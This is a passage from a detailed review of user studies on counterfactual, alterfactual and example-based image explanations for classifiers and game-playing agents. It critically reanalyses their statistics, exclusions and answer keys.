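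Hase and Bansal used film reviews and census records instead of images, but their procedure would also work for X-rays. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without access to the examples. Afterward, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The improvement between the two rounds measures the benefit of the explanations, but it might also include some benefit from seeing the examples twice, since nobody studied them a second time without explanations.

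One of their five explanation methods, Decision Boundary, resembles a row of counterfactual images. It shows a series of small edits that lead from the original review or record to a version that the model classifies differently. In the test on new inputs, people's accuracy fell by 0.92 percentage points after they saw these explanations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 points either way. In a second kind of test, people saw the explanation of an input and predicted the model's output for an edited version of it. There the method raised accuracy by 2.48 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

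The study had only 32 participants spread over ten combinations of data and method, so its results cannot rule out a useful benefit. They also come from text and tables, where a counterfactual changes a few words or values, and pictures might well be easier to learn from. But in this test, which prevented leakage, a counterfactual method did not show an advantage close to the one Mertes and colleagues found with the slider.

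### Images that change only what is irrelevant

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) tested a new kind of image alongside counterfactuals and included a group that saw no explanations. An *alterfactual* image changes the original as much as possible without affecting the classifier's decision. The researchers argue that this fills a gap left by counterfactuals. If a counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant that a bank's AI would have approved someone with a higher income, the applicant learns that income matters, but not whether gender does too. If gender doesn't matter, an alterfactual explanation would change it and show that the decision stays the same.

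Formally, let x be the original image, M the classifier, d a measure of distance and B the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between the two classes. The alterfactual is the image a that makes

d(x, a) as large as possible, subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B).

The last condition means that the classifier should be equally certain about the altered image and the original. A counterfactual does the opposite of what each condition requires.

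The researchers trained a GAN to make alterfactual and counterfactual images for a small network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in greyscale pictures with an accuracy of 96.7%. To estimate how far a picture lies from the network's decision boundary, they trained a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, on the network's second-to-last layer. Its boundary is flat, so the distance is easy to calculate. They penalized the GAN whenever an alterfactual was closer to the boundary or further from it than the original picture. The alterfactuals kept the original label 96.20% of the time, and typically changed the colour of the shoe or the width of the boot's shaft. The counterfactuals changed the label 87.70% of the time, for example by adding or removing the shaft. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the alterfactuals averaged 0.32 and the counterfactuals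 0.90.

The participants were 131 people aged 18 to 29, recruited at the University of Augsburg and divided into four groups of 32 or 33. One group saw only the shoes, and the others also saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. The task closely resembled the one in the X-ray study. Participants guessed the classifier's label for eight shoes, half of which it had misclassified, and learned its answer after each guess. Those given explanations could view them with a slider.

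| Comparison of guesses | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals against no explanation | 0.28 | 0.258 |
| Alterfactuals against no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Both against no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Alterfactuals against counterfactuals | 0.51 | 0.042 |
| Both against counterfactuals | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| Both against alterfactuals | 0.18 | 0.478 |

Counterfactuals alone did not significantly improve people's guesses. This is weak evidence that they don't help, because a study of this size would detect an effect of d = 0.28 only about one time in five, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8. Detecting an effect of 0.28 reliably would take about 200 people per group. The p-values are also not corrected for the six comparisons. At Im and colleagues' corrected threshold of 0.0083, the advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is no longer significant,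 but the other three significant differences still are.

The result complicates the case for leakage in the X-ray study, since people may not notice an answer that is available on the screen. The researchers used only shoes whose counterfactuals changed the label, so anyone who always answered with the opposite of what the counterfactual showed would have scored eight out of eight. The counterfactual group evidently did not do this consistently, because it did not score far above the group without explanations.

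It may have been harder to notice on the shoes than on the X-rays. Suppose the classifier has mistaken an ankle boot for a sneaker. The counterfactual makes the boot look a little more like a boot, and the participant has to infer from this that the classifier said "sneaker". The alterfactual makes this much easier. During training, the GAN learned to make alterfactuals that resemble the pictures to which the classifier gives the same label, and most of those pictures really are sneakers. The boot is therefore likely to turn into something that looks more like a sneaker, and the participant only has to name it. The instructions also told participants that the classifier would give the alterfactual the same label as the original.

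On this reading, alterfactuals may have done better because they made the answer more obvious, rather than because they taught people which features are irrelevant. The results of the feature-relevance task are consistent with this. After the eight guesses, participants rated how much each of four features influenced the classifier. Two were relevant (whether the shoe had a shaft and whether it had a raised heel) and two were irrelevant (the width of the shaft and the colour or pattern). The four groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.455), even though participants could look again at all eight shoes, the classifier's answers and the explanations while they answered. Analysing the relevant and irrelevant features separately also showed no significant differences.

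Another explanation the researchers offer is that people already know what distinguishes boots from sneakers. Even the group without explanations identified the relevant features very well, which left little room for improvement. The correct answers to this task were also uncertain, because the researchers chose the four features from their own experience with the classifier and from feature-attribution tools, including LIME.

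An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), found the reverse pattern. Alterfactuals helped people recognise which features mattered but made no substantial difference to their predictions. The experiment used a made-up classifier with numerical inputs, so participants could not rely on what they knew about shoes, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Together, the two experiments do not establish which kind of understanding, if any, alterfactual images improve.

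### New photographs with no explanation on the screen

In *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants first studied 25 photographs with the network's labels, and most groups also saw explanations. They then had to identify the label the network had given each of eight new photographs, which were shown without labels or explanations. This prevented the kind of leakage that is possible with the slider. The classifier was VGG-16, which Alqaraawi and colleagues had also used, and the photographs came from 80 ImageNet categories.

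The method the researchers wanted to test explains a label with what they call a *fault-line*, the smallest set of visual features that would have to be added or removed to change the label. For example, changing "goat" to "sheep" might require adding wool and removing the beard and horns. The researchers grouped similar image regions from the training photographs into 57 concepts, such as stripes and woolliness. They then searched for the fewest concepts that changed the network's label when added to or removed from its internal representation of the photograph. The explanation shows these concepts as cropped example pictures, so participants never see an altered version of the photograph.

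The full system also chooses which pair of categories to explain, by estimating from a person's earlier answers what they already understand about the network. Someone who doubts that the network can recognise people at all might be shown why it labelled a photograph "woman" and not "deer", while someone who already trusts it to recognise people might be shown why it chose "woman" over "man". The "ToM" in CX-ToM stands for *theory of mind*, the psychological term for reasoning about what someone else knows or believes.

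The study compared 11 conditions, each with 12 laypeople and five people with a background in computer vision. The comparison methods included the region-swapped counterfactuals of Goyal and colleagues. The table shows the main results on the researchers' measure of prediction, which they call *justified trust*.

| Explanation during practice | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Network's labels only | 21.4% | 28.1% |
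| GradCAM heatmaps | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LRP heatmaps | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| LIME heatmaps | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Region-swapped counterfactuals | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines for randomly chosen categories | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines for categories chosen by the system | 72.1% | 74.5% |

People shown region-swapped counterfactuals scored more than twice as high as people shown only the labels, and people shown fault-lines scored higher still. Choosing the categories to suit each person added only three or four points, so nearly all of the full system's benefit came from the fault-lines. Unlike the X-ray study, this one offers evidence that counterfactual explanations can help people predict how a network will classify new pictures.

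The evidence is less solid than the size of these differences suggests. One problem is that the published scores for justified trust don't seem to fit its definition. Akula and colleagues define it as the percentage of the network's correct answers that a person expects to be correct, plus the percentage of its errors that the person expects to be errors. Someone who guessed at random would score about 50% on each part, or 100% in total. But the published table gives 6.6% for random guessing, which is about one in 15. This suggests that participants were choosing from about 15 possible labels, and that the score is the share of labels they predicted correctly, not a measure of trust in the everyday sense.

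If so, the published spread of the scores is impossible. With eight test photographs, a person's score can change only in steps of 12.5 points. A group that averages 72.1% must have a standard deviation of at least five points, even if everyone scored either 62.5% or 75%. The table gives 1.1 points. The table's figures may not be standard deviations, but without knowing what they are, nobody can calculate an effect size from them or check how reliable the differences are.

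The researchers also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand before the study. This gave their method an advantage, unless they did the same for poor heatmaps and region swaps. Participants may also have learned more about the categories than about the network. ImageNet contains many similar categories, such as deerhounds and greyhounds, and people who see a fault-line that removes woolliness from a deerhound learn how to tell the two breeds apart. This knowledge alone would have raised their scores unless the network misclassified many of the test photographs.

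Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-50, a deeper network. Laypeople scored 38.1% with region-swapped counterfactuals, 21.6% with GradCAM and 58.3% with the full system. This replication adds very little because the groups now consisted of only four laypeople and two experts, and no group went without explanations.

### Removing objects from a photograph

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, compared generated images with real photographs on a much larger scale. Their system answers written questions about photographs (visual question answering). It is in effect a classifier that chooses one of 3,129 possible answers based on both the photograph and the question.

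To make a generated image, the researchers cut out a box covering 10% to 20% of the photograph and had a GAN fill the gap to match its surroundings, which usually makes an object disappear. They made two edited versions of each photograph, one without a region that seemed important for the question and one without a region that seemed unimportant. Unlike the counterfactuals in the other studies, these edits don't have to change the system's answer. Participants saw both versions with the system's answers and could judge whether its behaviour made sense. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each answered 20 questions.

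In one experiment, participants predicted whether the classifier would change its answer if another region were removed from the same photograph. Those who had seen two edited versions averaged 66.98% accuracy, compared with 61.30% for those who had seen only the original. Cases where the answer changed and cases where it did not are weighted equally, so chance is 50%. The improvement shows that people can apply what they learn from some edits of a photograph to another edit of it. But the comparison group saw no extra examples, so the experiment does not show whether other kinds of examples would have helped as much.

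The other experiment had better comparison conditions and a harder test. Participants saw the system's answer to a question about an original photograph and, in most groups, its answers for two further examples. They then predicted whether the system would correctly answer the same question about a different, real photograph.

| Further examples | System was right | System was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
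| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edited photographs, regions chosen from human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edited photographs, regions chosen from the system's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

The columns show how often participants predicted the outcome correctly when the system was right and when it was wrong. Random examples alone added more than four points to the average. Edited photographs added at most 1.5 points more than random examples did, and Alipour and colleagues conclude from this that controlled counterfactuals are more effective. But a 1.5-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.08 even if each of the roughly 5,600 predictions in each group had come from a different person. Every participant made 20 predictions,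 so the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests.

The edits beat random examples only when the researchers chose the region to edit using a dataset that records where people look when they answer the question. When they used the system's own attention, meaning the parts of the photograph that it gave the most weight, the average fell to 59.98%, below the average for people who had seen random examples. The more successful edits therefore depended on human annotations, which are expensive to collect and describe how people, rather than the system, answer the question.

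Real photographs produced the highest average, as they did in Borowski and colleagues' tests of single detectors, but they mostly made people more optimistic about the system. Participants who saw them recognised 85.88% of the cases in which the system was right and only 43.84% of those in which it was wrong, slightly fewer than people who had seen no examples. Alipour and colleagues illustrate how this can happen. Their system correctly answered "tennis" when asked which sport a photograph showed. It also correctly answered "baseball" for a real photograph of a baseball game, which suggests that it can recognise sports. But when the researchers removed the racket from the tennis photograph, the system answered "baseball", although they had added nothing about baseball.

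The group that saw edits based on human attention was the only one to recognise more than half of the system's errors. Compared with the group that saw random examples, it scored eight points higher on the errors but five points lower on the correct answers. Much of the difference therefore comes from greater scepticism, not a better sense of when the system fails. That scepticism would still be useful to someone for whom an unnoticed error is worse than a false alarm.

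## Finding which features the classifier relies on

To score a feature-relevance task, researchers have to know which features influence the classifier. The answer key for the shoes in Mertes and colleagues' study was uncertain. Answer keys for photographs usually are, because nobody can change the width of a boot's shaft without changing something else in the picture.

Sixt and colleagues avoided the problem by generating every image with a program that controls each feature separately. They could then measure how strongly each feature affected their classifier and score participants' answers against those measurements. In the comparison condition, participants saw unaltered images sorted by the classifier's output.

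### Two invented animals

The pictures come from Two4Two, a free program that draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The position of the other pair along the spine determines the species. In Peeky, that pair sits further in, so its head peeks out, and in Stretchy it reaches outwards.

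Leg position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52, an animal is equally likely to be either, so leg position doesn't help tell them apart. Sixt and colleagues added this overlap so that the classifier would benefit from using other features.

They planted two such clues. The first was the animal's colour, which ranges from blue to red. In the ambiguous band, Peekies tended to be blue and Stretchies red, so colour helped to tell them apart when the legs did not. This tendency faded as the legs became clearer. The second clue was the shape of the blocks, which ranges from cubes to spheres. Clear Peekies were mostly cubic and clear Stretchies mostly round, but in the ambiguous band the shape was random. A classifier did not need shape, because it added nothing to what the legs showed. Background colour and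 posture (how the animal bends and turns) had no connection with the species.

The animals are invented because people bring their own knowledge to real photographs. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) note in *Two4Two*, the paper that introduced the program, that some participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study of saliency maps speculated about horse-riding equipment. The *Two4Two* team first tested its counterfactual images on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Schüßler, one of the study's two lead researchers, reports in the dissertation *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* that participants' knowledge of human faces influenced their reasoning and that the resulting paper did not pass peer review. In an earlier dataset, objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, but a combination such as a dog in a bamboo forest looks so odd that people suspect the background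 immediately.

Schuessler and colleagues tested the first version of the animals, which had planted colour and rotation biases, on 30 people, who looked at 150 images sorted by the classifier's output. Most participants (83%) recognised that the classifier used limb position, but only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. The researchers wanted some participants to miss the biases, because if everyone could find them by looking at plain images, no explanation method could show an advantage.

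### Measuring what the classifier had learned

A bias in the training pictures does not necessarily end up in the classifier. To find out what theirs had learned, Sixt and colleagues generated pairs of images that differed in only one feature and compared the classifier's outputs. They calculated three measures for each feature:

| Feature changed | Label flipped | Median change in class score | R² |
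|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The first measure is the percentage of pairs in which the label changed. The second is the typical size of the change in the class score, regardless of direction. R², the share of the variation in those score changes that a straight line accounts for, shows whether a feature changes the score in a consistent direction. Making an animal bluer usually moved the score towards Peeky, so colour has a high R². Changing the background moved the score by about half a point, but the direction varied from picture to picture, so its R² is close to zero.

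Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. R² supports this division, but the other two measures do not clearly do so. Compared with changing the block shape, bending the animal flipped the label almost as often, and turning it changed the score more. A classifier trained on a limited set of images responds a little to everything, so a yes-or-no question about relevance requires a cut-off.

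### Three explanations of the same classifier

In the experiment, three groups each saw a different explanation of the same network, which labelled 96.7% of the test images correctly. Each explanation consisted of 50 images in ten rows of five.

The baseline was a grid of unaltered images from the dataset, sorted into columns by the classifier's score. The five columns ran from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy, each covering a fifth of the score range. Participants could look down a column to see what its animals had in common and along a row to see how the columns differed. Sixt and colleagues arrived at this layout after more than ten pilot studies. They cut the 30 rows of the 2021 version to ten because participants lost concentration.

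The counterfactual group saw the same five columns, but each row showed the invertible network's versions of one animal, from one end of the scale to the other. The network generated each row from an original image that participants did not see. This group saw ten animals in five versions each, while the baseline group saw 50 different animals.

The third group saw *concepts*, patterns in the network's internal activity that an algorithm finds without human labels. The algorithm split the activity of a middle layer into ten components, and the researchers kept the five whose strength correlated most with the class score. Participants saw each concept as two rows of example images with the matching regions highlighted. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34, so the best concept accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the score. This group's difficulty may therefore come partly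 from these particular concepts rather than from concept explanations in general.

After studying their images, participants answered five questions of the form "How relevant is the background for the system?" by choosing "relevant" or "irrelevant", and justified each answer in writing. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Calling every feature relevant would score 60%, because three of the five features were relevant.

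### Recruiting and screening

Sixt and colleagues pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. This stops researchers from choosing a test after seeing the results because it gives a significant difference. Sixt and colleagues expected people with counterfactuals to do better than people with the grid, and people with concepts to do worse.

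Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and had to be fluent in English and hold an academic degree. They watched three short videos that introduced the animals, machine learning, and the kind of explanation they would see. The videos' examples used biases that did not occur in the study. After each video, participants answered comprehension questions, and anyone who failed the same test twice had to leave. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer.

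A first study checked that the grid left room for improvement. Fifty people saw only the grid, and the researchers analysed responses from 43 of them. Of these, 86% recognised that the legs were relevant, 74% that the shape was, and 49% that the colour was, although colour was the classifier's second most important feature.

The main study collected 80 complete responses for each of the three explanations. Before the analysis, two annotators read the written justifications and removed people who had copied and pasted their answers or seriously misunderstood the task. This left 192 of the 240 participants.

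### Results for each feature

| Feature | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
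| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual group scored 3.7 points higher than the grid group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.441), and the effect size (r = 0.09) was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a medium or larger effect, so the result does not show that the two explanations are equally good.

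The concept group did far worse than the grid group (p < 0.001, r = 0.78). The paper's text gives the concept group's accuracy as 31.7%, but the table gives 32.2%, which matches the average of the five individual scores. The group scored below 50% on every feature, and confusion alone would not push answers that far below chance. More than half the group called the legs irrelevant, and four in five called the background relevant.

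Participants' comments explain some of this. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One wrote that, if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and the spine next to them, but every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. Highlighting also cannot separate features that occupy the same place, such as an animal's colour, shape and rotation. The concepts came from a layer that divides the picture into only 8 by 8 cells, so the highlights may have spilled over the animal's edges and made the background look important.

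The overall scores of the other two groups don't show two large differences between them, one in favour of each group. The counterfactual group found the colour bias much more often (82.3% against 59.2%, p = 0.033). But 13 of its 62 members wrongly called the background relevant, compared with three of the 71 people with the grid (p = 0.033). Everyone in the counterfactual group recognised that the legs were relevant, while ten of the people with the grid did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on shape or posture.

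Sixt and colleagues did not pre-register these comparisons of single features. They corrected the p-values for eight tests, which guards against chance findings among those tests but not against choosing the tests after seeing the data. For the legs, the paper reports a corrected p below 0.001, but an exact test on the published counts gives about 0.002 before any correction. The difference is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper reports.

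In the first study, a different group of people saw the same kind of grid, and 74.4% of them recognised the block shape as relevant, compared with 93.0% in the main study. Background scores were also lower in the first study (86.0% against 95.8%), as were colour scores (48.8% against 59.2%). Because two samples given the same kind of explanation differed by 19 points on one feature, a 23-point advantage on another feature needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

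### Why the background misled people

A sorted grid shows blue and red backgrounds in every column, so people can see that the background is not tied to either species. In the counterfactual rows, the background sometimes changed slightly as the animal turned from a Peeky into a Stretchy. To measure such changes, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to predict each feature's value from an image. They used an unbiased version of the dataset so that the network would not confuse one feature with another, and its predictions were almost exact. They then recorded how much each feature changed along a counterfactual row.

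On scales from 0 to 1, the leg position changed by 0.662 on average, the block shape by 0.624 and the colour by 0.440. The background changed by 0.045 on almost the same scale. The relevant features changed about 10 to 15 times as much as the background, so someone who compared the amounts would have answered correctly.

According to their written justifications, 29 people in the counterfactual group saw no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, which 9 considered too small to matter and 12 took as evidence that the background was relevant. One of the 12 wrote that "the background color changes in every case", and added that the change was a little subtle.

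This was a reasonable inference, because the tutorial had taught participants to find relevant features by looking at what changes along a row, and nothing on the screen indicated how large a change had to be to count. Schüßler argues that the images were also accurate in a sense, because every pixel slightly influences the classifier and the inverse reproduces all these influences. In his view, the counterfactuals calculated relevance correctly but failed to communicate it to users.

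The size of a change does not fully explain whether it misled people. One of the rotation angles drifted by 0.186, yet people with counterfactuals judged posture as accurately as people with the grid. That drift is hard to compare with the background's, which is on a different scale. The background may be more misleading because it fills most of the picture, so even a faint change in tint is visible everywhere. Posture is also harder to judge from the grid, where every animal faces a different way. The grid group scored 70.4% on posture, which left the counterfactual group less room to do worse.

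The problem probably affects other ways of generating counterfactuals. A GAN or a diffusion model can also add changes that do not come from the classifier, and viewers cannot distinguish these from changes that affect its output. Many generators include a penalty for moving away from the original image, which Sixt and colleagues' method lacked. This penalty might suppress a faint change in the background, but it could also hide a real but weak dependence. Another remedy would be to state in words which attributes changed and by how much.

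### "Every image must fit"

The written justifications show that the colour bias was hard to find because many participants expected a relevant feature to separate the two species perfectly. One person with the grid noted that there were both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, and argued, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, whichever explanation they had.

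Other participants described tendencies. One in the counterfactual group wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour" and Stretchy more likely to be pink. They noticed white animals at both ends of the scale but concluded that colour might still help the system to decide. Tendencies describe the classifier better because it adds up many small pieces of evidence. Blue raises the score for Peeky, but the classifier will still label a blue animal "Stretchy" if its legs are clearly stretched out.

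Expecting every image to fit a pattern misleads viewers more with a grid than with counterfactuals. In the grid, neighbouring animals differ in legs, colour, shape, background and posture, so a blue Stretchy looks like a counterexample. In a counterfactual row, the animal stays nearly the same while its colour shifts with the species, so viewers don't need to estimate a tendency across dozens of dissimilar animals. This is the most plausible reason for the counterfactual group's advantage on colour, although the study did not test it separately.

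Of the 71 people with the grid, 51 justified answers by citing the classifier's certainty. They paid most attention to the two "very certain" columns and the "unsure" column in the middle. Seeing the certainty helped some of them test their ideas, but 14 people were confused when the classifier was unsure about an animal whose legs clearly showed its species. Such cases suggest that something other than the legs moved the score in the opposite direction.

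Another 35 people, 20 of them in the concept group, counted how often they saw evidence for a feature. Across all groups, 71 people said they were unsure of their answers.

### How much the exclusions and the answer key matter

Reading the written answers to remove careless participants is sensible, but it removed very different numbers from the three groups of 80. The annotators excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group, nine from the grid group and 21 from the concept group. They agreed fairly well before discussing the difficult cases (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). They could hardly have avoided knowing which explanation a participant had seen, because a comment about rows or highlighted regions reveals it.

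If counterfactuals are harder to understand, excluding the people who misunderstood them leaves out part of the result. If everyone excluded had scored 50%, the score expected from guessing, the averages for all 80 people in each group would be about 76.7% with counterfactuals and 77.3% with the grid, and the 3.7-point lead would disappear. Automatic checks had already removed another 145 respondents, who had failed a comprehension test, skipped a video, run out of time or withdrawn. Researchers replaced them until each group reached 80. Some of those removed may have failed because they didn't understand their explanation, and the analysis covers only half of the 385 people who responded.

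The answer key works in the opposite direction. The published percentages are enough to calculate what each group would have scored if Sixt and colleagues had drawn the line between relevant and irrelevant elsewhere:

| How to mark the answers | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
| Published key | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| Shape counts as irrelevant | 68.4% | 63.7% |
| Posture counts as relevant | 76.1% | 72.7% |
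| Background counts as relevant | 72.9% | 62.5% |
| Without the background question | 85.9% | 77.1% |

The counterfactual group's lead ranges from about three to ten points, depending mostly on how answers about the background are marked. The published answer key is well justified, since the background has no consistent effect on the classifier's score. Under that key, however, the background question alone cancels much of the group's gain on the questions about legs and colour. The group percentages are not enough to determine whether the larger leads would be statistically significant.

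Averaging the five questions also gives every mistake equal weight. For someone checking a classifier before it goes into use, missing that it relies on colour is usually worse than wrongly suspecting the background. They can test a wrong suspicion by looking at more images, but they won't look into a bias they never suspected. By this standard, the counterfactuals did better than the overall scores indicate, if the colour result holds up.

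The yes-or-no format creates part of the difficulty. In the shoe study, Mertes and colleagues asked people to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a feature was relevant, which allows for degrees of influence. Sixt and colleagues could have asked participants to rank the features, because they had measured how strongly each one influenced the classifier, and all three measures put the legs first and the colour second.

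### From Peekies to photographs

Participants in this study chose from a list of five named features that included colour, so they knew to consider it. People rarely have such a list when they examine real photographs, and the feature that matters may be one they would not think to check, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Counterfactual images might be more useful there, because they can draw attention to a feature that the viewer had not considered. They might also be less useful, because a photograph has many more details that can change slightly even when they are irrelevant to the classifier.

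Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that performs poorly on their animals would be unlikely to do well on natural images in which features overlap. They give the example of race and gender in photographs of faces, which occupy the same pixels just as colour and shape do here. The argument is convincing for methods that fail, like the concepts, but a method that succeeds on eight blocks may still fail on faces. All participants also judged the same classifier with the same two planted biases, so a large sample makes the results more reliable for this classifier but not for others. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that different biases might be easier or harder to see.

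The classifier needed 261 million parameters to tell two block animals apart, because every step of its calculation had to be reversible. An organisation that wants counterfactuals of this kind has to build its classifier as an invertible network from the start, whereas the sorted grid works with any classifier, including one whose inner workings are secret.

Schüßler therefore later concluded that example images are "more than a baseline" and recommended that practitioners use them whenever possible. He suggests showing correct and incorrect classifications together and focusing on the images classified with the highest and lowest certainty. His claim that example images are just as effective as more elaborate methods goes beyond the evidence on counterfactuals. He also notes that users of the grid must work out for themselves which features matter, and that the grid would need many more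 images for more than two categories, so its usefulness there is uncertain.

Sixt and colleagues published their program, classifier, videos and study, and invited other researchers to outperform the grid. Schüßler cites a later study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a partial replication of the result on concepts, since it also found no benefit over example images. No other group appears to have published a test of counterfactual images against the sorted grid on Two4Two, so the evidence for that comparison still comes from 133 people and one classifier.

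## Telling a faulty model from a sound one

Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five features and asked which ones mattered. Someone who has to approve a classifier before a hospital uses it rarely has such a list, and may not know whether the classifier has a fault. For example, an X-ray classifier might rely partly on a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its images.

*Confirming* the flaw means checking whether a colleague who already suspects the tag is right. *Choosing* means saying which of two classifiers is faulty when the reviewer knows that one of them is, so a random guess is right half the time. *Discovering* means noticing the tag without any warning when the reviewer has only one classifier, and a guess will almost never succeed. People usually have this last task in mind when they hope to catch bad models with explanations.

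Researchers have tried counterfactual images on all three tasks, confirming, choosing and discovery, but unevenly. The feature questions on Two4Two are a form of confirming. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested choosing on 60 people in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing discovery, with 40 people.

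### Choosing between two game-playing agents

Olson and colleagues worked with programs that play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers. Such a program, called an agent, is in effect a classifier, because its network takes the latest frames from the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move, such as "move left and shoot". The frame corresponds to the photograph and the move to the label, so a counterfactual image is a slightly altered frame for which the agent would move differently. The main difference is that a frame has no correct label to compare the agent's move with.

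The researchers trained a sound agent and a faulty one. They masked the ship in the faulty agent's input, so it had no direct information about its own position. They had first tried other faults, but those were too easy to spot. An agent that received only half the screen stayed in that half, and one whose input left out the bullets spent most of its time under the barriers. The agent with the masked ship scored almost as well as the sound one, and people could not identify it by watching it play.

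To make a counterfactual frame, the method searches the agent's network for a nearby internal state in which a different move is more likely. A generator then builds the frame from that state's move probabilities and a short numerical summary of the original frame. The researchers trained the summary to contain no information about the agent's move, so anything connected with the move has to come from the probabilities, while everything else comes from the summary and should reappear unchanged. In the faulty agent's counterfactual frames, the ship never moved.

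None of the participants was an expert in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors, and asked which agent it was and which of the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers it failed to detect. Participants then studied ten frames from each agent, each shown with a counterfactual frame and a picture that highlighted the differences. For each frame, they ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the two questions again.

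Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual frames, and the others saw nearest neighbours, which were real frames from a recording of 25 million. For each original frame, the researchers picked the recorded frame that was most similar in the agent's internal representation but had led to a different move.

| Counterfactual frames | Chose the faulty agent, before | After | Also named the ship, before | After |
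|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Real nearest neighbours | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

After the explanations, 27 of the 30 people shown generated frames chose the faulty agent, compared with 14 of the 30 shown nearest neighbours. An exact test on these counts gives p < 0.001. The paper's own p-values are harder to use because one passage reports that nearest neighbours significantly improved people's choices, while a later one reports that fewer people chose correctly after seeing them (p = 0.14).

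The question about the ship is more informative than the choice between agents. Before the explanations, 36 of the 60 participants picked the right agent, but none of those 36 named the ship. Guessing among the four objects would have given about nine correct answers, so people probably found it implausible that an agent could play without detecting its own ship. The generated frames still led 18 of 30 people to choose the ship, which was again one of four options.

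Real images had beaten synthetic ones in Borowski and colleagues' tests of single detectors, but here they did worse than no explanation. Even the closest of 25 million frames often differed from the original in many ways, such as extra aliens or a restarted game. Sometimes the ship was in a different place, which hid the flaw. A generated frame could keep most of the screen unchanged. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers chose the alternative move differently to show each method at its best. They took the move that required the largest change for generated frames and the one that required the smallest for real frames.

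The study had no separate group without explanations, and the "before" scores come from the same people after the videos. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the people shown neighbours had the same practice and a second attempt, and their choices got worse. It is less clear that the counterfactual frames themselves caused it. When asked which part of the display they had used, participants shown generated frames most often answered "mostly highlights" (34% of 600 answers). Olson and colleagues also used a stronger training setting for the faulty agent's generator than for most others, so that its changes would be easier to see. The two agents' pictures may therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

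### Frames that did not change the agent's move

In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler, Olson and colleagues later fed these generated frames back to the two Space Invaders agents and found that only 17% to 18% produced the intended move. Most of the method's images are therefore not counterfactuals in the strict sense, and participants may have found the flaw because the ship stayed still, whether or not the rest of the frame would have changed the agent's behaviour. The test was somewhat harsh, since the agents expect four consecutive frames and received the same frame four times, but the team's new generator reached 70% for the sound agent and 53% for the faulty one under the same conditions.

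Their generator is a StarGAN, a GAN that translates images between several categories. They grouped recorded frames by the move the agent had chosen, then trained the StarGAN to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another and, as with CycleGAN, back again. The training uses the agent's moves directly, whereas the earlier method learned them only indirectly.

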